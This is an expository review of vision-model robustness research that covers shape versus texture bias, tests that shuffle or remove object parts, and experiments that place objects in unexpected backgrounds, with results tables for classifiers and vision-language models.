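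The index measures how distinct the classes are to one set of formulas, which may miss information that a network or a person uses. The program also picks its combinations from up to 512 dimensions using only 800 images, and measures the original separability on those same images. This probably makes the originals look more distinct than they are, so some of the apparent damage may arise because the altered images weren't used to pick the combinations. Three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends, but the conclusion applies only to these alterations and these networks.

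### Preference and reliance are different quantities

A network can prefer texture without relying on it. For example, a classifier could recognise every animal equally well from its outline alone or its fur alone, but always respond slightly more strongly to fur. Removing the fur would not reduce its accuracy, so its reliance on texture would be zero. But it would always classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, so its shape bias would also be zero. The 22% reported by Geirhos and colleagues and the 80% reported by Burgert and colleagues can therefore both describe ResNet-50 accurately.

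A classifier's preference predicts how it will behave when a surface is misleading, as with a camouflaged vehicle. Its reliance matters instead when the surface is missing, for example in fog or in a low-quality scan.

Even the cue that classifiers rely on most is unsettled, since it is local shape in one study and texture in the other. The best-supported finding is the narrower one that convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training use surface detail more than people do, and that newer training methods and transformers both reduce the difference.

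How much a network relies on shape, texture or colour also varies with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images. To make the results comparable, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as 0 and accuracy on unaltered images as 1. The networks for photographs lost the most accuracy when local shape was removed. Those for satellite images depended much more on texture, probably because fields and housing estates are repeating patterns. The medical networks relied more on colour than the others did, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Among the medical collections, removing texture moderately reduced accuracy on tissue slides and blood cells but had little effect on photographs of the retina or the skin. Results from the usual test images of cats and elephants are therefore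 a poor guide to which conflict would mislead a classifier of tissue samples.

### A vase with a watermelon's pattern

Style transfer distorts the whole image, whereas current image editors can repaint a single object without changing the rest. Liang and colleagues used this kind of editing to build their test of segmentation models, which includes the giraffe-patterned suitcase described earlier. Another of their images shows a vase with the green stripes of a watermelon. A model should mark the vase when prompted with "vase" and mark nothing when prompted with "watermelon".

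A language model wrote the editing instructions, and an image model made the edits. Human reviewers kept 2,146 of the 48,423 raw results (4.4%). The surface changes in 1,111 of these, the setting in 593 and the material in 442. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each system accepted the misleading prompt.

| System | Misleading surface | Misleading setting | Changed material |
|---|---|---|---|
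| SAM 3 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 66.3 |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1 | 4.7 | 63.3 |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0 | 25.5 | 62.7 |
| YOLO-World | 18.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 |
| SAM 3 checked by GPT-5.5 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 29.2 |

Most of these systems resist a misleading surface fairly well, whereas ResNet-50 gave 78% texture answers. The results are not directly comparable, because ResNet-50 had to choose one label, while a segmentation model handles each prompt separately and can accept both. SAM 3 both missed the real object and marked it as the misleading one in only 1.9% of the surface cases.

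SAM 3's poor result on changed materials may have the same cause as its good result on surfaces. When an airplane is made of cloud, the correct label depends on the surface, so the outline is misleading. A model that always went by outline would reject "giraffe" for the suitcase and accept "real airplane" for the cloud. SAM 3's results fit this pattern, so its 66.3% may reflect both a strong preference for shape and a debatable rule about what to call the cloud.

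Having GPT-5.5 check SAM 3's output reduced the overall acceptance rate for misleading prompts from 21.2% to 13.5%. Nearly all of the reduction came from changed materials, and the rate rose for misleading settings.

### Training in the order of infant vision

Babies have blurred vision, with little contrast and little colour, and may learn to use shape because they can see little else. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, applied this idea to networks. They used decades of measurements on people to estimate how sharpness, contrast and colour vision develop from birth to age 25. Their training program gives the network an age, which in one version increases by two months with every pass through the training images. The program blurs each image and fades its colours to suit that age. It also breaks the image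 into patterns of different coarseness and deletes those too faint for someone of that age to see.

A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34% on the original conflict images and classified 63.0% of ordinary photographs correctly. The version of the new method tuned for accuracy raised these figures to 70% and 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost about four points of accuracy, and the version tuned for shape reached a shape bias of 90%.

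Blur mattered little, although earlier attempts had concentrated on it. In a smaller version of the experiment, adding only the development of sharpness raised the shape bias from 34% to 41%. Adding only the development of contrast raised it to 73%, and adding all three raised it to 85%. Networks that received the same stages in random order became less shape-based than those that received them in sequence.

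A second test is more informative than the shape-bias score, which has the faults described above. It uses scenes whose elements together form a large, familiar shape that people recognise without effort. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified this shape in 8.7% of the images, and the version of the new method tuned for shape did so in 36.2%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, all since superseded, identified it in 12% to 21%, even though their prompts included an instruction to look for a shape. A network trained on stylised images identified it in only 14.3%, despite having a high shape bias. Stylised training had evidently taught the network to ignore surfaces without teaching it much about overall form.

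Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that neither more data nor altered training images will solve this problem, because texture bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks. The accompanying paper, *Position*, compares conflict and removal tests on minimal, tightly controlled images and finds that standard convolutional networks favor texture over overall shape whenever the two conflict. It attributes much of the dispute to researchers mistaking sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of overall shape, which fits the difference between Geirhos and Burgert. The stronger claim about architecture is harder to defend, because Lu and colleagues quadrupled ResNet-50's recognition of hidden shapes without changing its architecture. Still, 36% is low for a task people find easy, so the architecture may well impose some limit.

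An object's outline shows only part of its shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes that shading and inner contours also convey shape, especially from unusual angles. The study therefore replaced the textures on three-dimensional computer models and produced 120,000 images from many viewpoints.

### Large vision-language models

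In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original conflict images to vision-language models and asked them to choose among the 16 classes. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. Many of them used a CLIP image encoder, which has a shape bias of about 60% by itself.

Training with text may account for some of the shift towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image encoders trained with guidance from language rely much less on texture in conflict images than ordinary encoders do. But text is not necessary for the shift, since Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in DINOv2, which learns from images alone, as well as in OpenCLIP, which learns from captions.

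Unlike a classifier, these models accept instructions about which cue to use. Gavrikov and colleagues used an automated search for prompts to move one model's shape bias down to 49% or up to 72%. Instructions also have a limited effect on people. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to go by the surface and ignore the shape, about 70% of their answers still followed the shape.

The models' outputs also gave little indication of the conflict between shape and texture. In the three models whose probabilities Gavrikov and colleagues examined, nearly all the probability went to a single answer, so rejecting low-confidence answers would miss most conflict images. In one of these models, the two most likely answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases.

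Some failures may occur because a model does not recognise a cue, rather than because it prefers another. According to *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), leading models came close to people at recognising materials in three-dimensional scenes but did much worse on simple flat textures. They also struggled with abstract shapes that have no familiar name. Small networks trained specifically for these tasks did well.

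The closest evidence for current open models comes from *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), which tested versions of Qwen, Gemma and InternVL on seven conflicts. None sets shape directly against texture, but one combines the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0% of the time. The Gemma models named the object in the fine detail more often than the one in the coarse structure.

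Prompts had a limited effect here too. In the four models that received optimised prompts, requests for the coarse object succeeded 57–68% of the time, while requests for the left or right half of a picture almost always succeeded. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read each cue from the models' internal numbers. These classifiers identified the objects on the left and right with 96–99% accuracy, but the coarse and fine objects with at most 72%. This suggests that a prompt fails when the requested information does not reach the language model in a usable form.

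To get around this, Gavrikov and colleagues left two of the models unchanged but gave their image encoders 32 learned inputs alongside the patches of the picture. When these inputs were trained to favor the coarse object, both models named it about 99% of the time. When they were trained to favor the object in the fine detail, the models named that one 87% and 99% of the time. The encoders could therefore extract either cue from the picture, although a written request was not enough to make them do so.

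## Experiments that rearrange or remove the parts of an object

Burgert and colleagues cut a photograph into squares and shuffled them to measure how much networks rely on shape. The same method can test whether a model's classification depends on how an object's parts are arranged or only on whether they are present. A model that relies only on the presence of parts could miss a condition in which a patient's organs are mirrored, because every organ is still there.

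### A classifier that cannot use arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a network that ignores how the parts of an image are arranged. BagNet scores small squares of the image separately for every class. It then averages each class's scores over the whole image, so the position of a square doesn't affect the result, and converts the averages into probabilities. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, in images 224 pixels wide, the correct label was among BagNet's top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

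BagNet adds up its scores, so five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle would. It also recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers, because anglers in the training photographs hold the fish up to the camera.

BagNet's success means that a high score on ImageNet is poor evidence that a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts. Brendel and Bethge looked for signs that ordinary networks use it anyway. When they scrambled photographs in a way that roughly preserves local features, many became hard for people to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked parts of an image separately and then together. In BagNet, the effect of masking distant parts together exactly equals the sum of the separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than about 30 pixels apart,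 but parts interacted more in deeper networks.

### Swapped and blacked-out squares

In *Semantic-Syntactic Discrepancy in Images (SSDI)*, Tao, Ibrayev and Roy (2024) cut ImageNet photographs into squares and shuffled or blacked out some of the squares. The title refers to an analogy with language, in which an object's parts are the words and their arrangement is the grammar. The table shows how often a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, still gave the correct label.

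| Alteration | Share of image altered | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 81.07 |
| Two of four quarters swapped | 50% | 77.68 |
| All four quarters shuffled | 100% | 76.41 |
| Two of four quarters blacked out | 50% | 69.16 |
| 64 of 784 squares (8 × 8 pixels) shuffled | 8% | 77.31 |
| All 196 squares (16 × 16 pixels) shuffled | 100% | 36.98 |
| All 256 squares (14 × 14 pixels) shuffled | 100% | 4.13 |

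Swapping two quarters of an image reduces accuracy about as much as moving 64 tiny squares, although people notice the swapped quarters far more easily. An 8-pixel square holds only a fragment of an eye, so moving it damages the eye and leaves a speck elsewhere, which is closer to adding noise than to rearranging parts. A quarter of the image can hold a whole head, which stays recognisable in its new place.

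Tao and colleagues put the boundary between noise and rearrangement at about 16 pixels. That figure may partly reflect the model they used, ViT-B/16, which divides images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Shuffling squares of that size leaves each of the model's inputs intact, which probably explains why accuracy was 37% with 16-pixel squares and only 4% with 14-pixel ones.

"Dog" is still a reasonable label for a dog whose parts are in the wrong order, so the 77.68% is not in itself a failure. It would be more serious if nothing in the output indicated that the image was odd. To test this, Tao and colleagues made all 24 arrangements of each photograph's quarters and checked which one the classifier labelled with the most confidence. By chance, this would be the original 4.2% of the time. It was the original 12.8% of the time for ViT-B/16 and 0.12% for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 result is so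 far below chance that it suggests a systematic effect, not just insensitivity to arrangement. The test is strict, because the original has to score higher than all 23 other arrangements. Still, low confidence is a poor warning that an image is odd, as it is when shape and texture conflict.

### Silhouettes and visual anagrams

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes an early experiment in which researchers altered silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. When the researchers scrambled the parts, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the fine contour but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks failed.

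Baker (2022), in *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape*, released data on whole, fragmented and "Frankenstein" silhouettes. To make the Frankenstein silhouettes, Nicholas Baker and James Elder cut an animal's outline across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. This made the animals harder for people to recognise but had little effect on the networks. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, object that the flip leaves symmetrical shapes unchanged and that silhouettes can hide small differences in arrangement.

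Their own test uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An image generator produces both pictures at once by removing noise in small steps. Each step combines a change that makes one arrangement look more like a wolf with a change that makes the other look more like an elephant. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals. There are nine animals to choose from, so guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time.

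Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models on 72 pairs. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so details at the seams between pieces are evidently not enough to identify the animals. ResNet-50 scored 16.7% and a standard ViT-B/16 scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with text, scored 77.8%, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower than the standard ViT's (75.0% against 76.4%). The best models scored almost as well as people.

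Training on stylised images, which greatly increases shape bias, hardly changed these scores. How a transformer encodes position mattered more. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each place in the image. Versions that encode the relative positions of patches did better, and one common scheme of this kind raised the score from 23.6% to 51.4%.

These results show that some newer models use the arrangement of parts to tell one animal from another. Both pictures in every pair show a complete animal, so the results don't show whether the models would detect a misassembled one.

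### What vision-language models report

Tao and colleagues also gave 3,000 altered photographs to a version of Llama 3.2, an open vision-language model from 2024, and had ChatGPT check whether each answer mentioned anything unnatural. When two quarters of a photograph were swapped, the model mentioned something unnatural in 0.03% of answers when asked for the object's class, 0.67% when asked to describe the image, and 93.23% when asked whether the image looked natural or unnatural.

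Little can be concluded from the 0.03%, because the only question was about the class. The 0.67% is more worrying, because a person who relies on a description may not know there is something to ask about. A stress test therefore needs an open question as well as a direct one.

But the 93% probably overstates what the model could detect. It also answered "unnatural" for 97.2% of photographs in which only 196 of 12,544 two-pixel-wide squares had moved, a barely visible change to under 2% of the image. All ten conditions used altered images, so the experiment did not measure how often the model calls an unaltered photograph "unnatural". When the model had to pick the most natural of the 24 arrangements, it chose the original 4.0% of the time, no better than guessing.

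Newer models also fail when asked directly whether a part is visible. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part from an object in a real photograph, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. They made 452 such images and used the unedited photographs as the matched ordinary images. They asked models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

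| Model | Part reported visible in original (%) | Part reported missing after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 54.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8 | 46.9 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8 | 46.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5 | 45.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1 | 42.7 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2 | 39.6 |
| People | 100.0 | 97.6 |

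The wrong answers about edited images are prior-following errors. Every model described the absent part as clearly visible more often than as hard to see, so caution about a poor view does not explain most of the errors. The human score slightly overstates how well people do, because Luo and colleagues re-edited images that most of their three annotators got wrong or found too obviously edited, but only 21 of the 452 items needed re-editing.

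The researchers also gave the models a simulated report stating that an object detector had not found the part. This helped every model, and it helped more after the model's first answer than before the question. Even then, between 44% and 85% of a model's original errors remained.

Reassembling an object is harder still. In *JigShape*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed five leading models the numbered pieces of a jigsaw puzzle and asked for each piece's position. With 16 pieces, GPT-5.5 placed 70% correctly, while the other four models did no better than chance (6.25%). With 64 pieces, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell to 4%. Some of the errors may come from the difficulty of keeping track of dozens of pieces.

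Vision-language models use position when a question depends on it. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), removing order information from the image encoder's output significantly reduced accuracy on spatial questions. The models therefore have some information about how parts are arranged, but don't reliably use it to check whether an object is whole.

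### When ignoring arrangement is useful

In ordinary photographs, a fence or another animal often hides part of a dog. A classifier that recognized only complete dogs would fail on many of these photographs, so the 69% accuracy with half the image blacked out can count as a strength.

This is a good reason to tolerate hidden parts, but not parts that are visibly missing or in the wrong place. If a fence covers the spot where a leg should be, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and following the prior is reasonable, but if the spot is visible and empty, the image is strong evidence that the leg is missing. Nothing covers the gap in Luo and colleagues' photographs, and in a photograph with swapped quarters, the head is visible in the wrong place.

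A network that recognizes an object after its parts are rearranged may still fail when some of them are covered. Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018) showed VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, an image of a lion behind the thin bars of a cage, and it gave "lion" a probability of 77.7%. When they added four wider bars, the probability fell to 0.2%.

### Attempts to make models check the parts

Tao and colleagues built a detector for misassembled images and describe it as learning an "image grammar". One network labels each pixel with a part, such as nose or mouth. A second network moves through a fixed sequence of patches and uses the parts in one patch to predict the parts in neighbouring patches. If the predictions are far off, the detector flags the image. The researchers trained both networks only on natural images but used altered ones to set the threshold for flagging.

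They report detection rates of 70–90% on CelebA, a set of aligned face photographs, and 60–80% on SUN-RGBD, which shows rooms. The main weakness is false alarms, which would make up nearly all alarms where misassembled objects are rare. When two 30-pixel-wide squares were swapped in 256-pixel-wide images of faces, the detector caught 79.7% of the altered faces and classified 76.2% of all faces correctly. Half of the test faces were altered, so it must have flagged about 27% of the normal ones. For pictures of rooms with four large squares shuffled, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 51%.

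Part-based recognition builds the check into the classifier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, revived this older idea with a system called ROCK. It marks the parts in an image and then checks whether they touch as they should, for example whether a bird's head is joined to its torso. Each class gets a score:

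score = sum of (weight of link × confidence in link) over the links found

The weight is the link's share of all the links counted for that class in the training images. Parts that are often hidden, such as a cat's legs, therefore count for less, which partly addresses the objection about occlusion. ROCK resisted adversarial perturbations better than ordinary networks. In one comparison on 125 classes, it classified 33.9% of the perturbed images correctly, compared with 9.3% and 12.0% for two ordinary networks. Resisting tiny changes is different from detecting a wrong arrangement, though. The rules require only that two parts touch, so a head attached to the wrong end of the torso would satisfy them.

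Another approach is to train models on puzzles. *Spatial-SSRL* (2025) includes about 16,000 exercises in which a model must put shuffled patches or strips back in order, sometimes with one masked. The jigsaw results suggest a risk that models will learn to solve such puzzles without learning much about what the picture should look like. After training on interlocking pieces, Qwen3-VL-8B placed 97% correctly in 16-piece puzzles but only 10% when the pieces had straight edges, because it had mostly learned to match the tabs.

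A concept bottleneck model predicts named attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then chooses the class from those attributes alone. People can inspect the attributes, but earlier studies disagreed about whether bottlenecks make a classifier more robust. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a bottleneck version on generated images. They altered the images either by shifting the generator's input slightly or by switching individual attributes on and off.

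On images of birds, the bottleneck version changed its answer more often at every strength of both alterations, although only one of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On a simpler set of ten classes, both versions were almost perfectly stable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck shifts a model's sensitivity from one kind of change to another and does not always reduce it. Their measure counts any change of answer as instability, but switching five attributes of a bird may turn it into a different species, and then the answer should change. A list of attributes also cannot record that a beak is on the wrong side of the head unless its designers included an attribute for that.

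## Experiments that put an object in an unexpected setting

If most of the cows in a network's training images are on grass, the network can come to depend on the grass to recognise cows, just as it can depend on water to recognise boats. Researchers measure this dependence by keeping the object and changing its surroundings.

### Early demonstrations

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-labelling service photographs of cows. It labelled the cows in a pasture correctly but missed cows on a beach. For a larger test, they used camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when an animal triggers them. Each camera's background hardly changes, so a network can learn it along with the animals.

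A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest got 19.1% of pictures wrong when tested on other days at the same locations, and 41.0% wrong at nine new locations. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably does not explain the difference.

The background may not fully explain the higher error rate at new locations. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rate fell to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones, which was still more than double. The experiment shows that the classifier depended on familiar conditions, but it doesn't show how the classifier handles a conflict, because a coyote beside an unfamiliar bush doesn't contradict any expectation.

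In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at different positions in a photograph of a living room. In many positions the detector found no elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book it had previously found, and change its label for a chair to "couch".

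They then moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels. At 20.6% of the positions, the boxes or labels of the original objects changed substantially. When they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original objects, the figure was 4.5%. Most of the effect on the original objects therefore came from the pasted object covering them.

The remaining 4.5% is harder to explain, but one likely reason is that a detector's decision about a box also depends on pixels outside the object. In one picture, the detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. When the researchers blanked out everything except the cat, the label changed to "cat", and when they then added random noise outside the box, it changed to "dog". Detections also changed when they copied objects to a new place within the same photograph, so the disruption does not require an unfamiliar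 combination of objects.

### The background gap

Pasting can reduce accuracy even when the new background suits the object. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, designed a test that allows for this. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and called the collection ImageNet-9. A program cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph. In one version, the background came from the object's own class, and in another it came from a class chosen at random. They define:

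background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

One ImageNet classifier correctly labelled 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of the versions with a same-class background and 76.3% of the versions with a random background. Its background gap is the difference between the last two figures, 6.0 points. Accuracy fell by 19.9 points from the original photographs to those with random backgrounds, but most of that drop also occurred with same-class backgrounds, so a mismatch between object and setting does not explain it.

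The gap was 6–14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13–22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain this difference. These figures are averages over random backgrounds, and the worst backgrounds lower accuracy far more. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class.

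A random background may be only slightly odd or completely out of place, so Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how accuracy changes as the background becomes less related to the object. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes and pasted in objects from about 900 classes. They measured how related two classes are by how similar their weights are in the last layer of a classifier, which holds one list of weights for each class, and averaged this measure over ten classifiers.

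All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance between object and background grew, losing about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant pairs. The decline remained after statistical controls for the object's position, its size and the visibility of its pasted edge. However, it is an average across backgrounds, and accuracy rose with distance on a minority of them, more often scenes with human surroundings than natural ones. Distances based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of words produced a different curve, so the steady decline applies to similarity as classifiers learn it, which may not match what a person would find odd.

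### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

A classifier that relies entirely on the setting can still have high average accuracy if unusual settings are rare in the test. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. The task is to decide whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a duck, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

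Bird and background together define four groups. Suppose a classifier produces the following results on 1,000 images with roughly the same proportions. The counts are invented.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 730 | 726 | 99.5% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 34 | 85.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 220 | 209 | 95.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 6 | 60.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 975 | 97.5% |

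Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies, here 60%. If the classifier had misclassified all ten waterbirds on land, its average accuracy would have fallen only to 96.9%, but its worst-group accuracy would have been zero.

The invented averages are realistic. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The problem could not be seen from the average, or from the training results, because the model had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land.

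Ten images are too few for a reliable estimate of accuracy. If a classifier gets six of the ten right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. Sagawa and colleagues avoided such small groups by putting half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set. They then calculated average accuracy by weighting the accuracy on each of the four combinations of bird and background by that combination's share of the training set.

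### Training on the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images. Worst-group training instead minimises the average error of the group where it is currently highest. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's error is high, so that the group's images change the network more.

Worst-group training does little once a network fits every training image, because no group then has a high training error. On a second dataset, in which networks had to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% when this method was used with standard settings. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the network from memorising the images, either by penalising large weights or by ending training early. With a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training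 with the same penalty.

In a comparison that tuned each method separately, worst-group training raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group to 91.4%, from 63.7% with ordinary training, but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. Showing the network all four groups equally often achieved 88.0% on the worst group, so this simpler method provided most of the improvement. On a language task, however, worst-group training helped but equal sampling did not.

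Both methods need a group label for every training image, so someone must know in advance which cue is likely to mislead. The labels don't have to be perfect. For the celebrity photographs, the relevant groups combined hair colour with gender. When the researchers replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. But the method doesn't protect against a cue that nobody has thought of, such as a chest drain that reveals the diagnosis in an X-ray.

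### Unlikely objects and missing ones

A setting can make a model miss an object that is there or report one that isn't. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models for both errors, using unedited photographs. It asked questions such as "Is there a train in the image?" about pictures from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have marked the objects.

To find objects that are present but unlikely, the researchers ranked the marked objects in each photograph by size and split them into two halves. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the picture, and asked whether one of the smaller objects would also be there. If GPT-5 answered "no", the object could be used in a question whose correct answer is "yes".

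To find objects that are absent but likely, they used CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. For each photograph, they found the most similar other photograph and compared that second photograph with sentences such as "an image contains an oven". They then asked about the highest-scoring objects that were absent from the original photograph, so the correct answer was "no".

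The resulting test has 1,000 questions of each kind. A manual check of 300 questions found errors in 2%. Many of the conflicts are mild. In one example, the unlikely objects are an apple, a banana and an orange, which count as unlikely only because GPT-5 failed to predict them from the other objects.

The table shows F1 scores for all 18 models on ORIC and on POPE, an older test with similar questions about objects that mostly fit their scenes. Each score is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a model that always gives the same answer gets 33.3. The last two columns show the percentage of present objects in ORIC that each model missed and the percentage of absent objects that it said were present. Both are calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers.

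| Model | POPE F1 | ORIC F1 | Missed (%) | Invented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 | 25 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 29 | 13 |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7 | 76.9 | 28 | 18 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 87.0 | 74.8 | 18 | 31 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 88.1 | 74.4 | 19 | 32 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 81.0 | 72.0 | 7 | 46 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 87.6 | 71.6 | 43 | 12 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 86.8 | 71.0 | 41 | 17 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | 83.0 | 69.3 | 46 | 13 |
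| Phi-3.5-Vision | 86.2 | 67.8 | 41 | 23 |
| Emu3-Chat | 86.7 | 64.8 | 51 | 18 |
| GLM-4v-9B | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62 | 8 |
| VILA1.5-13B | 57.5 | 60.4 | 59 | 17 |
| EVE-7B-HD | 79.3 | 51.6 | 17 | 70 |
| BLIP-3 | 37.3 | 43.0 | 19 | 82 |
| Fuyu-8B | 40.5 | 34.2 | 1 | 99 |
| Chameleon-7B | 34.0 | 34.1 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 | 0 |

The last three models gave the same answer to nearly every question, so their scores don't measure the effect of the setting. The better models' F1 scores were about 8 to 22 points lower on ORIC than on POPE. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

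Conflict between an object and its setting increased GPT-5's rate of invented objects slightly more than its rate of missed ones. GPT-5 reported 4% of randomly chosen absent objects as present, and 16% of absent objects that were likely in the setting, a rise of 12 percentage points. It missed 18% of randomly chosen present objects and 28% of unlikely ones, a rise of 10 points. It still missed more objects than it invented because it also misses many objects that fit their setting. InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL also had a larger rise in invented objects, but Emu3, the fourth vision-language model compared, did not.

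Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL on 600 questions of the same kind about other photographs. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the correct answers in the required format more likely. F1 rose from 79.6 to 82.8, nearly all because invented objects fell from 15% to 10%. Missed objects fell only from 25% to 24%. The score on AMBER, another test of whether models describe pictures accurately, rose from 87.5 to 90.5, but the score on a test with visual illusions hardly changed. The main comparison was with the model before this training, so some of the gain may come from practice with yes/no questions in general.

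### A scene inside an object's outline

However, a conflicting scene does not lower every model's accuracy. *Semantic Apertures* (Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou, 2026) turns the outline and main inner edges of an object, such as a guitar, into a clear patch on a fogged mirror, with an unrelated scene visible through it. The patch has the shape of a guitar but the colours and textures of the other scene.

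Eight image models recognised 12–65% of the objects when their shapes were black on plain grey, but only 0.2–23% in the finished pictures. To find the cause, the pictures were built in stages. DINOv2 recognised 54.2% of the shapes once they were placed in the mirror, 15.0% with heavy fog and only plain grey behind it, and 6.5% with the unrelated scene and the rest of the picture added. Most of the loss therefore occurred before any competing scene was added. The fog stage also reduces contrast and changes the shape's appearance, so fog alone may not be responsible.

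In another test, they kept the fog the same and changed only what was behind it to a photograph, a scrambled version of it with no recognisable objects, or a single shade. The table shows the percentage of objects that six of the models recognised. The other two recognised almost nothing.

| Model | Photograph | Scrambled | Single shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
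| ConvNeXt-B | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| DINOv2 | 15.3 | 14.0 | 25.2 |
| CLIP | 5.8 | 5.3 | 16.2 |
| SigLIP2 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 41.5 |

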